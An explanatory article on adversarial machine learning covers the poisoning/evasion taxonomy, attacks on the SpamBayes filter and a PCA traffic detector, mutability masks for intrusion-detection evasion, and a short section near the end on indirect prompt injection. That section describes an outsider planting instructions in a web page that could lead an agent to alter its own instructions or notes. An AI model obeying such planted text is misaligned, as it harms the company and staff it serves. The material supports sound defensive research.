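# Domain and feature-space limits on attacks against machine-learning classifiers

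## Classifiers, features and the 2011 taxonomy of attacks

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. In machine learning, a learning algorithm works out the sorting rules from past examples, called training data. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, security firms use them to catch network intrusions and malware (harmful software), and banks use them to catch fraud. In all these uses, some people try to make the classifier fail. Spammers and malware writers, for example, change what they send. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of learning methods that can withstand them.

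Attackers usually face limits on what they can change. A spammer can put any words into a message but cannot control the information that mail relays add to it. Huang, Joseph and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that anyone studying an attack should first identify such limits, and that the limits vary considerably between applications. Their paper also contains a taxonomy of attacks that the field still largely uses.

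### From a message to a label

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam message whose full text is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Most learning algorithms work on numbers, so a spam filter must first convert the text into numbers. It splits the message into tokens (words and other short strings) and checks them against a list. If the list contained only buy, invoice, meeting, now and watch, the message would become (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), because it contains the first, fourth and fifth entries. Each position in this row is a feature, a measured property of the input that the classifier uses. The whole row is the feature vector, and the classifier labels the message as spam or not spam from this vector alone. A real filter uses a far longer list.

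A classifier's label cannot depend on anything its features leave out. Barreno and colleagues compare the sales pitch with a harmless rearrangement of it: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages mean different things, but a filter that records only which words occur gives them identical vectors and therefore the same label. A filter that counted words would distinguish them only because "you" occurs once in the sales pitch and twice in the rearrangement.

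A feature map is the procedure that turns a real object into a feature vector. Barreno and colleagues describe several feature maps that a designer might choose for email. One records whether each token is present, another compares each word's frequency in the message with its frequency in ordinary language, and a third counts every sequence of *n* characters.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the general definition. The problem space Z is the set of real objects in some domain, such as emails, programs or PDF files. The feature space X is the set of numerical vectors on which the classifier works. A feature map is a function

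φ: Z → X ⊆ ℝⁿ

that takes an object z to a vector x = φ(z) with *n* entries. The classifier, g, takes x to a label, so the label of an object is g(φ(z)). The definition also covers deep neural networks, which compute many of their features internally instead of receiving them from a designer. Since φ can send two different emails to one vector, an attacker who has picked out a promising vector has no automatic way back to an email, a difficulty that later research has studied at length.

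### Three axes

A security classifier produces a false negative when it passes a malicious input as harmless, and a false positive when it flags a harmless input as malicious. Huang and colleagues treat attacks as a game about such errors. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses one procedure for tampering with the training data and another for tampering with the data that the finished classifier will meet. The algorithm learns a classifier from the training data, whether or not the attacker has altered it, and the outcome depends on how the classifier's labels compare with the true ones.

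The first axis of the taxonomy, influence, concerns which of these procedures the attacker can use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and alters an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it. Huang and colleagues call attacks that alter training "causative" and attacks that do not "exploratory". In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of the field, Biggio and Roli note that "poisoning" and "evasion" have become the more common names. "Exploratory" is slightly broader than "evasion" because it also covers attacks that only probe a classifier to learn something about it.

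The second axis is the type of security violation. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs through as false negatives. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes useless. A privacy attack extracts confidential information from the learner, such as information about the people whose data it learned from. Huang and colleagues treat the third axis, specificity, as a continuous spectrum from targeted attacks, which aim at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim for any error in a broad class.

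The first two axes cut across each other. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the combinations with attacks on a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training | Harmless messages reuse the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to pass it | Spam messages contain many ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| Attacker does not influence training | The spammer rewords a message so that the filter fails to recognise it | The spammer forges the victim's address as sender, and bounces and angry replies swamp the victim's inbox |

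Each of the four types can be targeted or indiscriminate, which makes eight classes. The bottom right cell is unusual because the flood of replies does its damage without fooling the classifier. Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks of that type on the learning component of a system. They suspected that someone who wants to cause disruption and cannot influence the training data has better ways to do it.

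### What attackers can do and what they know

Attackers with the same goal may differ in what they know and what they can change. One spammer may know exactly which header field a filter reads but be unable to alter it because a mail relay writes that field. Another may be free to use any word but not know which words make the filter more likely to classify a message as legitimate. Biggio and Roli therefore describe an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability separately, as does NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its standard terminology for the field.

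Huang and colleagues offer two models of an attacker's capability. Under the insertion model, the attacker has complete control over a small number of data points. A spammer, for example, can write any message but can send only a limited number, so the natural measure of an attack is the number of messages it needs. Under the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited degree. For example, someone who adds traffic to a network can raise the volume in every time slot but cannot dictate the total in any of them, because other people are using the network too. The natural measure here is the size of the change. Capability also depends on which class of data the attacker can reach. Outsiders can usually create only malicious examples, while an insider might be able to alter benign ones.

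Knowledge has three parts in their account: the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. To decide how much of each to grant the attacker, Huang and colleagues turn to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. In their wording, the security of a system "should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy". They apply it with different force to each part:

- Designers should assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that attackers know the encryption algorithm.
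- Designers may try to keep the features secret, but they should examine that hope carefully. Many tasks have standard features that everyone uses, and an attacker may be able to approximate unusual ones with simpler ones.
- Secrecy is most realistic for the data, which organisations often protect for other reasons. Even so, a spammer knows at least the messages that he or she has sent to the filter.

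An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the classifier exactly and plan the best possible attack on it, but Huang and colleagues warn that a model which grants this much knowledge may be too pessimistic. In their own study of network traffic, they allowed the attacker only to add traffic and varied how much the attacker knew. One attacker knew nothing about current traffic, a second could see the volume at one compromised entry point, and a third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. They concede that nobody could have the third attacker's knowledge and say they included this case to find the limits of the method.

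An attack can succeed even when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the target. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned a spam filter to make it block a particular legitimate email. They tested the attack on 20 such emails, using 300 attack messages for each. When the simulated attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter still changed its label for 60% of the targets.

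Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker who supposedly knows nothing about a system must have some idea of what kind of features it uses. Adding code that never executes to a malicious program, for example, has no effect on a detector that examines only the program's behaviour while running.

Limits on an attacker's capability have a clear advantage over secrets because they still hold when the attacker knows how the defence works. A spammer cannot alter the relay's header field, however much they learn about the filter. A defence that relies on such a limit is therefore compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle, provided the limit is real.

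### SpamBayes and the traffic detector

Huang and colleagues reason from two systems that their group had already attacked. SpamBayes is a free spam filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or as ham, the customary word for legitimate email. Nelson and colleagues set out how it works. The filter splits the header and body of each message into tokens and gives every token a score. If *a* is the share of training spam that contains the token *w*, and *b* is the share of training ham that contains it, the raw score is

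P(w) = a / (a + b).

Suppose "watch" occurs in 40 of 1,000 spam messages and in 10 of 1,000 ham messages. Its raw score is then 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. SpamBayes next pulls the score towards a prior belief *x*, with a strength *s*, to an extent that depends on the number *n* of training messages that contain the token:

f(w) = (s·x + n·P(w)) / (s + n).

With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the score for "watch" falls only slightly, to about 0.79, because it is based on 50 messages. To score a new message, the filter takes its most significant tokens and combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests. This yields H, which approaches 1 when the token scores are high, and S, which approaches 1 when they are low. The message score is (1 + H − S) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1. With the default settings, SpamBayes labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above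 0.9 and "unsure" in between. The calculation treats tokens as independent, so a word's score does not depend on the words around it.

The other system monitors a backbone network, the core that carries traffic between distant cities. Lakhina and colleagues proposed it in 2004 to detect abnormal traffic volumes, such as those of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a target with traffic. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested it on data from Abilene, a backbone with 12 nodes. Its features are the traffic volumes on 54 links: 15 connections between nodes, counted once in each direction, plus one link into and one link out of every node. Each volume is averaged over five minutes, so a week of traffic forms a table of 2,016 rows and 54 columns. The detector applies principal component analysis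 (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. Normal traffic lies close to a subspace spanned by four of these directions. The detector projects each row onto this subspace and flags an anomaly when the residual, the part that the four directions don't account for, exceeds a statistical threshold. Nobody labels the training data, so the detector learns what is normal from whatever traffic passed through the network during training.

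### Three considerations, written for poisoning

The taxonomy predates the 2011 paper. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the text of a spam email could fool simple filters. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues then proposed the three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), with integrity and availability as the only violations. They deliberately left aside how raw network events become data points, but noted that the mapping from raw data to the classifier's space is often hard to reason about, which might make it difficult for attackers to exploit what they know of the classifier. The studies of SpamBayes and the PCA detector followed in 2008, and the 2010 article defined the feature map.

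Huang and colleagues added privacy to the second axis in 2011. In section 3.1 of their paper, they also named three considerations that determine how an attack can proceed. "Domain limitations" come from how the application works and how people use it. "Contrasting feature spaces" refers to what the learner's choice of features allows an attacker to do. "Contrasting data distributions" refers to properties of the data that may conflict with the learner's assumptions.

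All three belong to the paper's discussion of poisoning, where the examples are attacks on SpamBayes and the PCA detector. Huang and colleagues discuss real-world evasion separately, in section 4.1.2, where their main concern is that an attacker must submit real emails rather than vectors. The 2019 book *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, separates the two topics in the same way. Its part on poisoning has a chapter each on SpamBayes and the PCA detector, and "Real-World Evasion" is a section of a later chapter on evading a trained classifier.

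Much of the later research on these limits concerns evasion, and only some of the points about poisoning apply to it. A spammer has no more control over a relay's header field after training than before it. But a restriction on how users label the messages a filter learns from hinders only poisoning, because evasion doesn't require changing the training data.

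## What the application lets an attacker change

A domain limitation belongs to the application. Two organisations can therefore run the same learning algorithm on the same features and still face attackers with different powers, for instance because only one lets strangers open accounts. Huang and colleagues consider it essential to describe the attacker's control over the features accurately, and they begin by observing that this control varies in degree.

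### Three degrees of control

An attacker can set some features to any value and cannot change others at all. Between these are features that the attacker can influence but not fully determine, because they are partly random. Huang and colleagues find all three kinds in email. A sender fully controls the content of a message, partly controls its route and arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail relays add on the way.

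A spammer chooses when to send a message, but queues and network delays add an unpredictable amount of time before it arrives. The effect of this delay depends on what the filter computes from the arrival time. A spammer who sends at 3 a.m. can be almost sure of the result if the filter records only whether the message arrived at night, but can only guess it if the filter records the exact second.

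A sender can also forge some of an email's relay information. Each relay adds a header line that records where the message came from. The sender can't change the lines that the recipient's own mail servers add, but can insert false lines before sending the message, and these look like traces of earlier relays. A designer who treats relay headers as out of an attacker's reach must therefore ensure that the feature uses only lines from trusted servers.

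### Who labels the mail

In a poisoning attack, the attacker also needs the training messages to carry useful labels. SpamBayes gets its labels from the people who use it, and Huang and colleagues work out from this which attacks are realistic:

1. Individuals and small organisations use SpamBayes to filter their own email. It is hard to believe that they would mislabel messages on purpose to corrupt their own filter.
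2. An attacker who needs false labels must therefore trick users into supplying them.
3. Users are hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. They are easier to trick in the other direction, for example with a legitimate message that the attacker has scrambled and filled out with spam-like elements.
4. Attacks that need spam with a ham label are therefore unrealistic, while attacks that need ordinary words in messages with a spam label are realistic.

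They therefore built an availability attack using messages that contain many ordinary words. The messages don't read like normal advertising, but a user would probably still mark them as spam.

An attacker can raise a word's spam score by sending messages that contain it, if the user marks them as spam. The filter computes a token's raw score as P(w) = a / (a + b), where a is the fraction of spam messages containing the token and b is the fraction of ham messages containing it. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 2 of 1,000 spam messages and 50 of 1,000 ham messages, which gives a score of about 0.04. If the user marks 100 attack messages containing "meeting" as spam, the word now occurs in 102 of 1,100 spam messages and its score rises to about 0.65, which makes legitimate mail about meetings look more like spam.

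An attacker who wants to get advertisements for watches past the filter has the opposite task. In the earlier example, "watch" had a raw score of 0.8. If 100 messages containing the word were added to the training set as ham, its score would fall to about 0.29, but if the user marked them as spam, it would rise to about 0.93. The attack therefore works only if the messages are labeled as ham, and users are unlikely to label them that way.

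This argument rules out integrity attacks that depend on mislabelled messages, but not all integrity attacks do. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, the attacker sends harmless messages that use the words of a planned spam. A user who marks one of these as ham has labelled it correctly, but the label still trains the filter to associate those words with ham. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on what people do with unexpected but harmless mail from a stranger, which the labelling argument doesn't cover.

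Huang and colleagues mention one exception in a footnote. Many users of a web-based email service may be malicious and may intentionally mislabel messages. A spammer could open accounts, send spam to them and mark it as legitimate. The algorithm and features are the same, but step 1 of the argument no longer holds, so the attack on "watch" becomes possible.

The exception matters only if the service trains one filter on all its users' labels, because a spammer who mislabels messages in an account with its own filter damages only that filter. With a shared filter, the protection depends on how many accounts a spammer can open and how much weight the service gives to each. Huang and colleagues class this attack as a kind of insider threat and leave it for future work.

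### Adding traffic to a backbone network

Nobody labels the PCA detector's training data, so an attacker has nobody to trick, and Huang and colleagues conclude that both integrity and availability attacks are potentially feasible. The limits in this case concern the traffic itself:

- Every link has a physical capacity that the total traffic cannot exceed.
- The attacker has no control over existing traffic and so cannot delay or discard it.
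- The attacker cannot falsify the traffic reports that reach the detector through SNMP, a standard protocol for monitoring network equipment.

Together these leave an attacker who can only add traffic. If link *l* carries a volume x of other people's traffic in time slot *t* and has a capacity c, the attacker's addition a must satisfy

0 ≤ a(t, l) ≤ c(l) − x(t, l).

A link that can carry 10 units and already carries 7 has room for at most 3 more.

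The three limits are not equally firm. Capacity limits every attacker, but the ban on removing traffic rests on an assumption about the attacker's position in the network, because someone who had taken over a router could discard packets that pass through it. This is relevant to the study because one of its simulated attackers watches traffic at a compromised entry point. An attacker who can watch traffic can't necessarily drop it, but a designer would want to know why the study assumes this one can't.

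The limit on reports depends on the attacker's plans. Huang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the attacker wants to keep both the poisoning and the later denial-of-service attack hidden until the denial-of-service attack has succeeded. An attacker who cared less about exposure, and who could reach the reports, might well falsify them. A defender can rely on a link's capacity without knowing anything about the attacker, but relying on the other two limits requires guessing who the attacker is and what they want.

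### Insertion, alteration and the malicious class

Huang and colleagues' insertion model, in which the attacker fully controls a few data points, suits SpamBayes. If the training set has N legitimate points and the attacker adds k, the attacker's share is

α = k / (N + k).

In one of their experiments the filter started with 10,000 messages, so an attacker with a 1% share had contributed about 101.

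The alteration model suits the backbone, where the data points x₁, …, x_T, one for each time slot, exist whatever the attacker does. The attacker turns every x_t into x_t + a_t, subject to a limit on the total change:

‖a₁‖ + ‖a₂‖ + … + ‖a_T‖ ≤ B.

Huang and colleagues report this change as the average percentage increase in traffic per link. In their general description of the model, an attacker may add or remove traffic, but under the limits above, their own attacker can only add it.

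The wrong model would badly misrepresent what an attacker can do. The alteration model would require a spammer to edit other people's mail, and the insertion model would require a network attacker to control all the traffic in a five-minute measurement, including everyone else's. Even for spam, the insertion model slightly exaggerates by giving the attacker complete control over a data point, because relays add header lines to the message and the recipient labels it.

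Huang and colleagues also assume throughout that the attacker is an outsider who can produce only malicious data. Under this assumption, an attacker trying to evade a classifier disguises malicious inputs and leaves benign ones alone. When an attacker tries to poison a spam filter, the attacker's messages end up labeled as spam, as expected from the argument about users.

The restriction fits the backbone less well. Each data point there mixes the attacker's traffic with everyone else's, and the detector takes the week's traffic to represent normal behaviour. An outsider who adds traffic therefore changes points that would otherwise have been benign. The restriction does not hold at all for malicious account holders on a web-based email service, since they can put whatever they like into the ham class.

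### Grading the features of network traffic

Researchers who attack network intrusion detectors have since explicitly grouped features by how much control the attacker has over them. Such a detector usually works on flows. A flow is the set of packets that two machines exchange over one connection, and its feature vector records packet counts, sizes and timings. The forward direction runs from the machine that opened the connection, and the backward direction carries the replies.

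Many attack methods come from image recognition, where researchers usually assume that the attacker can change every pixel. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, object that this is unreasonable for network traffic. Their example of a feature outside the attacker's control is the round-trip time, the time a packet takes to reach the other machine plus the time the answer takes to come back. (Strictly, an attacker has some control even here: a machine can wait before it answers and so lengthen the measured time, though it cannot make packets cross the network faster.)

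Sheatsley and colleagues also separate limits on the adversary from limits of the domain. The first kind restricts which features, or how many, a particular attacker can change, while the second restricts which inputs are permissible for any attacker. For example, a packet that violates the internet's protocols is not permissible, even if the attacker could write every field in it.

Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020), in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, built the difficulty of changing each feature into the attack itself, so that the search takes it into account. Their work sorts features into four groups:

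- features that nobody can modify;
- features that the attacker can modify freely;
- features that the attacker can modify but that depend on others, so that the attacker must recalculate them;
- features that are extremely difficult to modify.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this grouping to three groups. Their detector uses 76 features. Five are "modified features", which the attack may change within the range of values found in the data: the number of packets in each direction, the total size of the packets in each direction and the duration of the flow. Eight are "related features", such as packets per second and average packet size, which are calculated from those five. The other 63 are "unmodified features" and stay fixed. They justify this grouping by pointing out that real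 attackers can split or pad packets, inject extra traffic and change the timing of what they send.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, uses a rule to determine which features an attacker can change. Attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. Under this rule, an attacker can change 42 of 82 flow features. These describe the packets sent in the forward direction, the duration of the flow, its pauses and bursts, and overall sizes and rates. The attacker cannot change features of the server's replies, protocol fields, TCP flags (control markers in packet headers) or initial window sizes (how much data each machine will accept at the start).

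| | Attacker sets the value | In between | Attacker cannot change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Arbitrary control, as over email content | A random part, as in arrival time | Out of reach, as with relay headers |
| Teuffenbach and colleagues | Freely modifiable | Dependent on other features, or extremely difficult to modify | Immutable |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 modified features | 8 related features | 63 unmodified features |
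| Zaro | 42 features | No separate group | 40 features |

The middle column contains quite different kinds of features. A feature can depend on others without being uncertain. For example, packets per second follows exactly from the number of packets and the duration. A feature can also be difficult to change even though the result of changing it is fully predictable. The later groupings have no separate category for Huang and colleagues' random features, and all of them treat the outcome of a change as known.

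An attacker who can change 42 features is not necessarily eight times as powerful as one who can change 5. Many of Zaro's 42 are totals, averages and rates, some of which Zhang and colleagues would count as related features. The real disagreement is about the packets the server sends back. Zhang and colleagues let the attack choose the number and total size of these packets, and Zaro does not.

### The mutability mask

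An attack program needs this grading in a form it can compute with. The usual form is a mutability mask, a list m of ones and zeros with one entry per feature. If x is the original feature vector and δ is the change that the attack would like to make, the altered vector is

x′ = x + m ⊙ δ,  with m ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ.

The symbol ⊙ means that the program multiplies the mask and the list of changes entry by entry. The program applies a change where the mask has a one and leaves the feature as it was where the mask has a zero.

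Suppose a flow has 20 packets sent, 15 packets received and a duration of 2 seconds, so x = (20, 15, 2). The proposed change is δ = (10, 5, 2). Under Zaro's rule, the mask is (1, 0, 1), so the result is (30, 15, 4). Under Zhang and colleagues' grouping, the mask is (1, 1, 1), which gives (30, 20, 4).

Related features must then be recalculated. If the vector also contains packets sent per second, that entry must fall from 10 to 7.5, because the flow now has 30 packets in 4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues give such a feature a zero in the mask, which stops the attack from choosing its value, and recalculate it afterwards. A zero can therefore mark a feature that never changes or one that changes only when other features do. The same group kept this procedure in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applying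 the mask entry by entry and then recalculating.

A list of ones and zeros cannot express every limit in this section. It has no way to record that an attacker may raise a value but not lower it. A more flexible form gives each feature a lower and an upper bound:

ℓᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

For a fixed feature, both bounds equal the original value, and for a feature that can only grow, the lower bound does. The upper bound for a backbone link is its capacity. Researchers often combine a mask with such bounds. Zaro keeps every value within the range found in the training data and also limits the size of each change. The largest budget that Zaro treats as realistic lets an attack roughly double a typical feature. A larger budget, meant as a stress test, lets an attack multiply it by about five.

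### How much depends on the mask

The number of features a mask lets an attacker change is a poor guide to the attacker's chances. Sheatsley and colleagues let an attacker control only five features, chosen at random, and still produced misclassified examples about half the time. In the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the mask and the recalculation together cut the effectiveness of one standard attack by more than half. But their strongest attack, under the same restrictions, applied one fixed change to every flow and, at its larger budgets, made the detector miss about 90% of malicious flows. Two of the five features it could set freely describe the server's replies, so the 90% figure carries less weight if attackers cannot control those features.

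Zaro's results also depend on the mask, but in the other direction. Two of the four detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, combine the votes or scores of many decision trees. Both still caught 99.7% of the altered attack flows when changes stayed within the realistic budget. An exact search, which checks every permitted combination of changes rather than only promising ones, confirmed that almost no successful evasion existed within the limits. A small neural network did worse, catching 90.9% of altered flows at the realistic budget and 18.7% at the larger one.

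Zaro had not expected the trees to resist attack so well, and suggests, but has not verified, that many of their decisions use replies and flags, which the mask treats as features the attacker cannot change. If so, the 99.7% is only as reliable as the zeros in the mask, and some of those are debatable. For example, an attacker with full control of a machine also controls its networking software, and so can set the initial window size that the machine announces. By Zaro's own rule that attackers control what their machine sends, the attacker seems able to change that feature. The exact search cannot check whether the zeros are right because it takes the mask as given.

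Without a mask, a test can change features that a real attacker doesn't control. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) lets its attacks change every feature of four security datasets. On one network traffic dataset, a random forest's accuracy fell from 96% on unaltered data to an average of 18% across the range of change sizes. The features in that dataset include a time-to-live value that the machine at the other end sets in its own packets. The 18% therefore measures how sensitive the classifier is to changes in its inputs, and a real attacker could probably not reduce accuracy as much.

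Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge the problem and call for separating features that attackers control from those that are derived or fixed by a protocol. They think unrestricted changes are easier to justify for phishing, where the attacker builds the fraudulent page and chooses its address, and so directly controls most features of both.

### Replies that the attacker provokes

An attacker can influence a server's replies but not fully control them. Requesting a larger file will usually bring back more data, and sending more packets will usually bring more acknowledgements, but the server may refuse, return an error or slow down. The replies are therefore an example of Huang and colleagues' feature with a random part, which both recent groupings simplify. Zhang and colleagues give the attack too much freedom, because it can choose a number of replies that the server would never have sent.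 Zaro restricts the attack too much in one respect, because the replies stay the same even when the attacker's own traffic doubles.

Zaro's mask doesn't fully exclude the victim's replies either, because its 42 features include averages and rates for the whole flow, which depend partly on those replies. Zaro acknowledges this but argues that the choice is safe for the paper's purpose. The paper aims to show that detectors which withstand altered versions of known attacks may still miss new kinds of attack. A stricter mask would weaken the simulated attacker and make the detectors look even more robust to altered attacks, widening the gap between their results on altered and new attacks. The argument works for this conclusion, but it doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

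What an attacker can change also depends on who controls the machine at the other end. In a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, the attacker may control both an infected machine and the server that sends it commands, and so can also change the server's replies. A single mask for all malicious traffic will therefore be wrong for some of it. A careful study might use one mask for attacks on a stranger's server and another for traffic between two machines the attacker controls.

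### Additions without removals

In some applications, an attacker can add to an input but cannot safely remove parts of it. Sheatsley and colleagues note that earlier attacks on malware detectors often only added content, such as extra bytes at the end of a program file, because this leaves the working parts of the program unchanged. Removing code could break the program.

When features record only presence or absence, an add-only attacker can change a zero to a one but not the reverse, so whether a feature can be changed depends on the program. The attacker can add a component that the program lacks, but can't change the feature for a component that the program already has and needs. The attack therefore has to compute a new mask of changeable features for each input.

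An attacker who can only add traffic to a flow can still lower features that are averages or ratios. Suppose a flow contains 10 packets totaling 10,000 bytes, an average of 1,000 bytes per packet. If the attacker adds 10 packets of 100 bytes each, the flow has 20 packets and 11,000 bytes, and the average falls to 550 bytes. A defender therefore can't assume that every feature will only rise.

### A stated income and a credit record

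In loan applications, the division between features an attacker can and cannot change seems cleaner at first. Suppose a lender's classifier uses the income that applicants state on a form and the debts in their record at a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from lenders. Applicants can state any income they like but cannot edit the bureau's record, so the mask seems to be one for income and zero for debt.

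An applicant's control over the income feature depends on what the lender does with the form. If the lender replaces the stated income with a figure from a payslip or tax record, an applicant who wants to lie would have to forge a document or find an employer who will help. The feature may be called "income" in the lender's database either way.

A zero for debt in the mask means that the applicant can't change the recorded debt. This holds on the day of the application, but over several months a borrower can pay off a credit card and the record will change. This is hardly an attack, because the record still matches the borrower's real debts. A mask for a lending classifier therefore needs a time horizon, and it should distinguish a change in the record from a change in the facts behind it.

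Combining data the applicant cannot change with data the applicant supplies can also undo the protection. Lenders often look at debt payments as a share of income. If the bureau's record shows payments of $1,500 a month and the applicant states a monthly income of $4,000, the share is 37.5%. If the applicant claims to earn $5,000 instead, it falls to 30%.

### A web page that an agent reads

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads material and acts on it, for example by searching the web or sending email. Suppose a company runs one for its staff. The company writes the system instructions, which set out what the agent should and should not do, and an employee writes a request. To carry out the request, the agent opens a web page that an outsider wrote. The model receives the instructions, the request and the page as text.

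An outsider can attempt an indirect prompt injection by planting instructions for the model in material it will read. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists this attack as a route to availability, integrity and privacy violations. It lists ordinary prompt injection under the same three headings and also under misuse, which NIST's presentation of the taxonomy describes as deliberately getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's use.

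The same NIST presentation lists these attacker capabilities: control of the training set, control of the model, control of the source code, and query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. The list describes which parts of a system an attacker can access, so it is broader than a mutability mask, which describes only which parts of one input the attacker can write. Two attackers may both have query access even though one can write the whole input and the other only a single field. Someone who writes a web page may never query the agent, because an employee starts the task and the agent fetches the page.

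The mask has ones for the words of the page and zeros for the system instructions and the employee's request. The zeros are correct as long as the outsider has no way to change the text they cover. An agent that can edit its own instruction file, or save notes that it later treats as instructions, may give the outsider a way, because the outsider's page could lead the agent to make a change that the outsider could not make directly.

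An attacker's inability to change part of the input protects a language model less than it protects a spam filter. SpamBayes scores tokens independently, so a suspicious token in a relay's header keeps its score whatever the spammer writes in the body. A language model interprets the parts of its input together, so an outsider who cannot alter the system instructions may still change how the model applies them through the text of a page it reads.

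## How the learner's features help or limit an attack

A mutability mask records only which features an attacker may change. How much a permitted change achieves depends on how the designer turned real objects into numbers. If a filter records only whether a message contains "watch", a spammer can change that feature in just one way. If it counts how often the word occurs, the spammer can raise the number as high as they like. Huang and colleagues call this, their second consideration, "contrasting feature spaces" and illustrate it with their two case studies.

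### Many small features or a few large ones

SpamBayes has a feature for every token that could occur in an email, so the number of features is practically unlimited, but the attacker has little influence on any one of them. The filter records only whether a message contains a token, so writing "meeting" fifty times in one message affects training no more than writing it once. In the earlier example, raising the score of "meeting" from about 0.04 to 0.65 took 100 messages, so a few messages that use a few words can't do much damage.

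But a single message can contain very many tokens, and each token affects its own feature independently of the others. Huang and colleagues' availability attack exploits this by putting an entire word list in each message, so they call it a dictionary attack. One of their lists had 90,000 words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Nelson (2010) found in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that an attacker who contributed 1% of the training set could make the filter unusable.

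The PCA detector has only 54 features, one for each link, but each can take any value up to the link's capacity. Extra traffic between one entry point and one destination changes the volume only on the links along its route, but it can change it a great deal. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated denial-of-service attacks when nobody had tampered with its training data. The miss rate rose to 28% when an attacker who could see the traffic at one entry point added enough during training to raise the average link's volume by 10%.

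A defence that suits one of these systems may be useless for the other. Limiting how many features one data point can change would severely weaken the dictionary attack, but the network attacker needs only a few links. Limiting how far any one feature can move would hinder the network attacker but not the dictionary attack, which already moves every feature by the smallest possible step.

### The contrast in a linear score

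Huang and colleagues draw this contrast for poisoning, but it applies to evasion as well. The arithmetic is simplest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose the classifier flags an input when s(x) is above 0, and a malicious input scores 3. The attacker must lower the score by 3. If all the features are yes-or-no features and no weight is larger than 0.5 in either direction, each change lowers the score by at most 0.5, so the attacker must change at least six features. In general, if the score must fall by Δ and the largest weight has size w_max, the attacker needs at least

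Δ / w_max

changes, rounded up.

At best, the attacker needs to change six features, and six are enough only if each has the full weight and the attacker can change it in the right direction. For example, a spammer who can add words but not remove them needs six words that are missing from the message and that the filter treats as strong signs of legitimate mail. If only four such words exist and nothing else helps, the score falls by 2 and the filter still flags the message. Filters that learn from ordinary mail usually give the spammer many such words to choose from. Huang and colleagues cite two groups, Lowd and Meek and Wittel and Wu, who attacked spam filters by adding these "good words".

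Now suppose the classifier also has a numerical feature with no upper limit, and each additional unit lowers the score by 0.1. The attacker can raise this one feature by 30 units and leave everything else alone. A mask that allowed changes to this feature and no other would look very strict, but it wouldn't stop the attack. An upper limit on the feature would help. If it could rise by only 20 units, the score would fall by 2, and the attacker would have to find at least two yes-or-no features to make up the rest. (Whether the attacker can afford 30 units is a separate matter, which depends on what a unit is.)

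A numerical feature has this power only if the score keeps changing as the feature grows. A decision tree compares a value with fixed thresholds, so raising the value past the last threshold has no further effect. Designers can also compress large values. North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, took logarithms of the numerical features before training their intrusion detectors. If the designer in the example replaced x with ln(1 + x) and kept the same weight, the attacker would have to multiply 1 + x by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Training on the compressed values would produce a different weight, so the real difference would be smaller, but large changes to a single feature would still bring rapidly diminishing returns.

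### Room outside the features

A classifier must give the same label to any two objects with the same feature vector, so an attacker can change anything the features don't measure without affecting the label. Only changing the features can prevent this, however much training data the classifier has.

Huang and colleagues cite an early case from intrusion detection. A system call is a request that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The detector stide uses a fixed-length window to learn which short sequences of system calls occur when a program runs normally, and treats unfamiliar sequences as signs of an intrusion.

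Suppose a program normally makes the calls open, read, close, open, write, close, and the detector's window covers two calls. The detector learns five pairs: open–read, read–close, close–open, open–write and write–close. An intruder then makes the program read a second file instead of writing to it, which gives open, read, close, open, read, close. Every pair in this sequence also occurs in the normal run, so the detector raises no alarm. A window of three calls would catch the intruder, because close–open–read never occurs in the normal run.

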